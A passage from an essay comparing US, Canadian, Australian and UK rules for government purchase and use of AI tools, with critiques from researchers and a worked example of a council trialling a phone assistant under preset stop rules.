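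OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires officials to identify the "reasonably foreseeable" uses of a tool before they buy it. According to the OECD, the memo applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. The requirement works well for software that reads tax forms, but the foreseeable uses of a general chatbot include most of what an office does.

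The memo does not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The rules presumably apply to Microsoft's Copilot when it is a separately priced assistant, because it is then mainly an AI product, but Copilot as a feature of a department's existing Office subscription might count as part of the word processor.

M-25-22 is strongest on testing. When an agency evaluates a tool independently, it must use its own data, which should resemble the real work and stay hidden from the supplier, like the 500 old letters that the benefits office kept back. Other parts are looser. Agencies should review a tool's value "to the extent practicable" and decide "where practicable" what would make them retire it, so an agency can buy a tool without deciding what result would end its use. An official must authorise the system before it goes live, but that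 approval covers security, not benefit.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes closer to putting the need first. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a summary of a client's information, prepared for an officer who decides eligibility. The 8,800 medical summaries that caseworkers in the benefits office made with a chatbot would therefore fall under Canada's rules, and probably outside America's. The directive also covers a pilot if its output contributes to decisions about real people.

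Officials must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they start designing a system and again before it goes live, and then publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions. Officials describe what clients need and how they found out, how well the service meets its targets now, and how the system should change that. They must also state whether they considered a process without automation and why they preferred to automate. The need-first manager took nearly the same steps before buying anything.

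The answers have limited force, though. An official who has considered no alternative can tick "no" and proceed. The lowest rating for how well the system will meet clients' needs is "slightly effective", so nobody can record that it probably won't work.

The score measures risk, not benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points for risk and up to 75 for the steps officials take to reduce it. The percentage of risk points sets one of four impact levels, and systems at higher levels have to meet more requirements. If officials earn at least 60 of the 75 points, they deduct 15 percent from the risk score. A system with 88 risk points scores 52 percent, which is level III, or "high impact", but the deduction lowers it to 44 percent, which is level II. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing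 the answer to a risk question can make a system look safer. But some of the newer questions, such as those about bias in training data, offer "unsure" as an answer.

The senior official who runs the programme is responsible for the assessment and may well want the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside or independent experts must review it from level II upwards. Riskier systems also need approval from higher up. The department must publish information on how well a running system meets its objectives, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019). If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees spending and administration, can choose the penalty.

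Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not cover drafting documents, brainstorming, or chatbots that direct people to government websites. The law that set up the Canada Revenue Agency also excludes it from the directive, so the rules did not bind the agency when it built its chatbots. In the review that led to the 2025 amendments, officials wanted the directive to cover more organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The scope guide dated 24 June 2025, the day of the amendments, still lists the agency as excluded.

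Compliance is hard to judge because published assessments show which departments completed one, but not which systems should have had one and did not.

### Australia's registers

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which ran the Copilot trial, published version 2 of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies must check every new use of AI against a list of criteria while designing it, and record the result. If a use meets any criterion, the agency must name an accountable owner, enter the use in an internal register and complete an impact assessment before deployment (DTA, 2026). The owner describes the purpose and expected benefits, but need not have measured the benefits.

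A board or senior executive must take charge of high-risk uses and review them every year, according to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers. The agency using the AI also reports these uses to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Early experiments are exempt if they create no security or privacy risks.

Australia's policy has the most useful provision for general assistants. According to the DTA, when one AI product has many uses, an agency can treat it as a single use case and apply the safeguards its riskiest use needs, or treat each use separately, with its own owner and register entry. The benefits office would have to either manage its whole chatbot as though every request were a medical summary, or register the summaries separately. Most offices would sensibly choose the second option, but they would first have to notice that caseworkers are using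 the chatbot for summaries.

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin these checks, and some are still preparing. The National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA) says in its AI statement that it "will establish" an assessment process and "will maintain" a register. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* follows one department's statement through 2026, with a language model summarising each change. In January the department promised approved performance measures for every use of AI, which was the closest it came to requiring a result from each use. By July the statement no longer included that promise, although the department still said it would monitor the effectiveness of its tools. It had also banned any use outside an approved use case and begun pilots of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

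### Britain's advice

The United Kingdom relies more on advice. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials. One is to use the right tool for the job, which includes accepting that an established technology may solve a problem better than AI. A supplement on AI to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluation, encourages departments to plan the evaluation early and estimate what would have happened without the tool.

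Officials who followed both documents would start with a need, but neither document gives anyone the power to stop those who don't. The binding requirements are the Green Book's appraisal of significant spending and the compulsory transparency records, and a cheap general chatbot can fall outside both. Departments have followed the advice unevenly, as the differences between the Copilot trials show.

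| Rules | What officials write before launch | Benefit | Who can refuse or stop | What mostly escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 (use) | Impact assessment for high-impact uses | Expected, compared with the existing process | The official who accepts the risk, or the chief AI officer | Pilots, and AI that is not a principal basis for a decision |
| US, M-25-22 (buying) | Foreseeable uses | Tested where practicable | Nobody, on grounds of benefit | Common software with AI built in |
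| Canada | Published assessment covering need, current performance and alternatives | Expected, with results published later | The official in charge, or someone more senior for riskier systems | Drafting, website chatbots, the tax agency |
| Australia | A check on every new use, and a full assessment for some | Expected | The agency itself | Early experiments, and uses that meet no criterion |
| UK guidance | Nothing compulsory | Evaluation advised | Nobody | Any tool outside the spending and transparency rules |

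### Tools that fall between two tests

These duties usually apply when a tool affects decisions about people or is expensive. A general office assistant often meets neither condition, because it makes no decisions of its own and a bundled or heavily discounted licence looks too cheap to appraise.

Most of the rules are designed to prevent harm, but a harmless tool may still not be worth having. If 100,000 staff each spend five hours learning to use an AI assistant, their time costs £15 million at £30 an hour. An assessment of rights and safety would not show whether the tool was worth that cost.

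### Policing and the case for evidence first

Some researchers think rules like these can't work for general-purpose AI at all. Relins and Birks (2026) argue this about police forces in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They point out that building a tool with older AI meant testing it. To train a program that predicts reoffending, developers had to define the outcome, collect past cases and measure the errors, which they could then break down by ethnic group. This was slow and expensive, so forces had few such tools and outside researchers could keep up with them. With a general model, an officer can create a new application by writing a prompt, and nobody has to test it.

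The testing is also harder. An incident summary has no single correct version, and it can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Word choice may also be biased, for example if a model describes people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed". A model's explanation of its answer can also be convincing but wrong about how the model reached it.

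Relins and Birks think the usual safeguards fail for these tools. Experts have no agreed method for evaluating them in police work. An officer who checks a summary properly has to read the whole file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Extra scrutiny for high-stakes uses doesn't help either, because the stakes depend on who reads the output. An incident summary looks like routine administration until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. This is a serious objection to all the rules above, since officials have to classify a tool before they know who will use its output.

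They make four recommendations:

- Official guidance should separate narrow tools from general-purpose AI. A narrow-looking product that runs on a general model should count as general.
- Where a narrow tool could do the job, a force should prefer it. If none could, the force should record why.
- Forces should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on the particular police tasks.
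- An independent body should produce that evidence and decide when it is sufficient. It should have the power to suspend a tool and to require new tests when the supplier changes the model.

Relins and Birks overstate how hard the testing is. The Canadian Digital Service had experts check 800 chatbot answers to real questions. A police force could have experienced officers list the facts a supervisor would need from 300 closed incident reports. If the officers listed 1,500 facts and the model's summaries left out 45, the omission rate would be 3 percent. The test would probably miss subtle differences in tone, but it would catch many of the omissions that could leave someone in danger.

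Their point about human checks is stronger for summaries than for output that people can quickly compare with an original, such as Extract's maps. But a force could check one summary in 20 thoroughly and use the results to judge how far to trust the rest.

The pause that Relins and Birks propose would require evidence before operational use begins, but they also argue that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions. A shadow trial could meet both requirements. The model would summarise live reports for three months while officers worked as before without seeing the summaries, and researchers would then compare the summaries with the officers' work. Without such trials, a pause could last indefinitely, and police forces would lose the benefits that Relins and Birks accept are real.

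The presumption in favour of narrow tools is the easiest recommendation to adopt, because a police force does not need a new law to record why no narrow tool would do. It would not guarantee good tools. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some narrow police systems have a poor record, and the Department for Work and Pensions launched its narrow letter scanner after limited testing.

The independent body would be the biggest change. Under M-25-21 the reviewer works for the agency that wants the tool, and in New York the comptroller could criticise the city's chatbot but not switch it off. Relins and Birks want a body independent of suppliers, the police and the government departments that have promised savings from AI. They concede that no country has one. The nearest British example is Police.AI, a new national centre for AI in policing. It would have little independence if it also had to promote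 the tools it judged.

### Added capacity and preset triggers

American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to new circumstances. An agency that hands decisions to software its own staff can't explain gives up both. The professors conclude that agencies should adopt a tool only if it strengthens those abilities.

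Officials could turn this into a practical test by writing down what the office will be able to do that it can't do now. The letter scanner at the Department for Work and Pensions would pass easily, because staff could not read 25,000 letters every day in search of people at risk. A system that only imitated caseworkers' judgement at a lower price would do badly. But almost any time saving could count as added capacity, so the test is much more useful if officials also have to show later what the office did with that capacity.

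Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, accepts that governments will have to act before the evidence is complete. Strict early rules may prove wrong, while waiting for proof may let harm continue. Xavier proposes adaptive risk management, in which officials classify each use by the kind of risk, the sector and whether they can reverse a mistake, then agree triggers in advance. For example, if complaints about a tool doubled in a month, the department would have to suspend it until someone independent had reviewed it. Officials would also review all their arrangements every three or six months.

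A rule with a trigger suits a technology that changes quickly, and it is far less disruptive than a general pause. However, Xavier has not tested this approach, and a trigger works only if someone can observe the condition that should set it off. The Department for Work and Pensions can't see which letters its scanner misses, so a limit on missed letters would never take effect.

### A council and its telephones

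Suppose a council is considering an AI assistant to answer its phones. The assistant would give general information, so in Canada it would probably fall outside the directive, and Britain's compulsory transparency records apply to central departments, not councils. The council therefore sets its own conditions. The figures in this example are invented.

About 6,000 people phone the council each week. Its thirty agents can help 4,200 of them, and the other 1,800 give up. Staff listen to 400 recorded calls and find that 35 percent are about bins, 20 percent chase a repair or an application, 15 percent are about paying council tax, and 30 percent need a person's judgement. The council sets an objective of answering everyone by the end of the year, with no increase in the number who have to call again.

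Without AI, the council can text residents when a bin round is running late or when their repair or application moves forward. It expects the texts to prevent 700 calls about bins and 600 calls chasing progress each week. That would leave 4,700 callers a week, 500 more than the agents can help. The council introduces the texts first and spends two months checking the estimate.

The remaining calls about bins and council tax come to 2,300 a week, and the assistant must resolve 500 of them, or 22 percent, to close the gap. Four more agents could instead help about 560 people a week for £128,000 a year. The assistant would cost £110,000, including regular checks. The council requires it to resolve a quarter of the calls, or 575 a week, which is slightly more than the extra agents could manage. A call counts as resolved if the person gets an answer and doesn't phone again about the same matter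 within two weeks.

Before any resident uses the assistant, staff ask it 300 questions with known answers, three times each, because New York's chatbot gave different replies to the same question. At least 97 percent of its answers must be right. Calls about homelessness or someone's safety always go to a person.

For 12 weeks, callers whose phone numbers end in an even digit reach the assistant first, and the others join the normal queue as a comparison group. People who ring back from the same phone therefore get the same treatment each time. Each group makes about 13,800 calls, enough to detect a difference of about one and a half percentage points in the share of people who have to phone again. The trial can't compare the two groups' waiting times, because every call the assistant resolves shortens the queue for both. The council can estimate the effect on waiting times by switching the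 assistant off in some weeks.

**The stop rule.** Each week, staff check a random 200 of the assistant's calls. If 12 or more contain a wrong answer, the council suspends the assistant. An assistant that is 97 percent accurate would reach that number by chance in only about one week in 50. The council also suspends it at once if someone in danger can't reach a person. After 12 weeks, the council ends the trial if the assistant has resolved less than a quarter of its calls, or if its callers phone again noticeably more often. The finance director makes that decision, because the manager who chose the assistant would find it harder to admit that it had failed.

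The contract lasts a year, with a fixed price and no minimum number of calls. The council owns the recordings and the test questions, and can go back to the old phone menu within a day. It will not cut any agents' jobs until the assistant has worked for six months. The supplier must give notice before changing the model so that staff can repeat the 300 questions. OMB recommends similar terms in M-25-22, including a right to return to an earlier version when a new one performs worse.

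The checks would take staff about 250 hours: 27 listening to calls, 20 writing the case, 50 agreeing the correct answers, 30 marking the test and 120 on the weekly samples. At £30 an hour this comes to about £7,400, or 7 percent of the assistant's first-year cost. If the texts turned out to prevent 1,800 calls instead of 1,300, the council would not need the assistant and would save the whole £110,000.

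### A lighter version for tools that are easy to withdraw

Residents in this example get the texts from the start, and half of those with routine questions can use the assistant during the trial, which partly answers the objection that five months is too long to wait. Still, the same process would be far too much for an office that wants 50 people to try a chatbot on their own drafts.

For an internal tool that staff can stop using within a month, one page should be enough. The manager would write down:

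- what the tool is for, even if the answer is "to find out what people use it for"
- who owns it and what it costs
- what information staff must not put into it
- that nobody may use it for decisions about named people
- the date on which access ends unless the owner renews it

The end date is the most important line, because it makes someone look at the tool again. A renewal would take an afternoon and require no comparison group or business case. The owner would ask 20 randomly chosen users what they had done with the tool in the past week and check a few of the results.

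The tool would move to the full process if staff regularly used its output in decisions about individuals, if it were connected to case records, if its bill rose above an agreed limit, or if the office signed a contract it couldn't leave quickly. These are preset triggers of the kind Xavier recommends. They depend on what people do with the tool rather than how a manager first described it.

Relins and Birks would reply that a harmless-looking summary can still reach someone who makes a serious decision. A one-page form can't prevent this, but the owner could reduce the risk by asking users where their drafts and summaries went next. Managers will also be tempted to describe every tool as light, as American agencies can with an open-ended pilot. An internal auditor could read one form in 20 and visit the office to check whether the description still fits.
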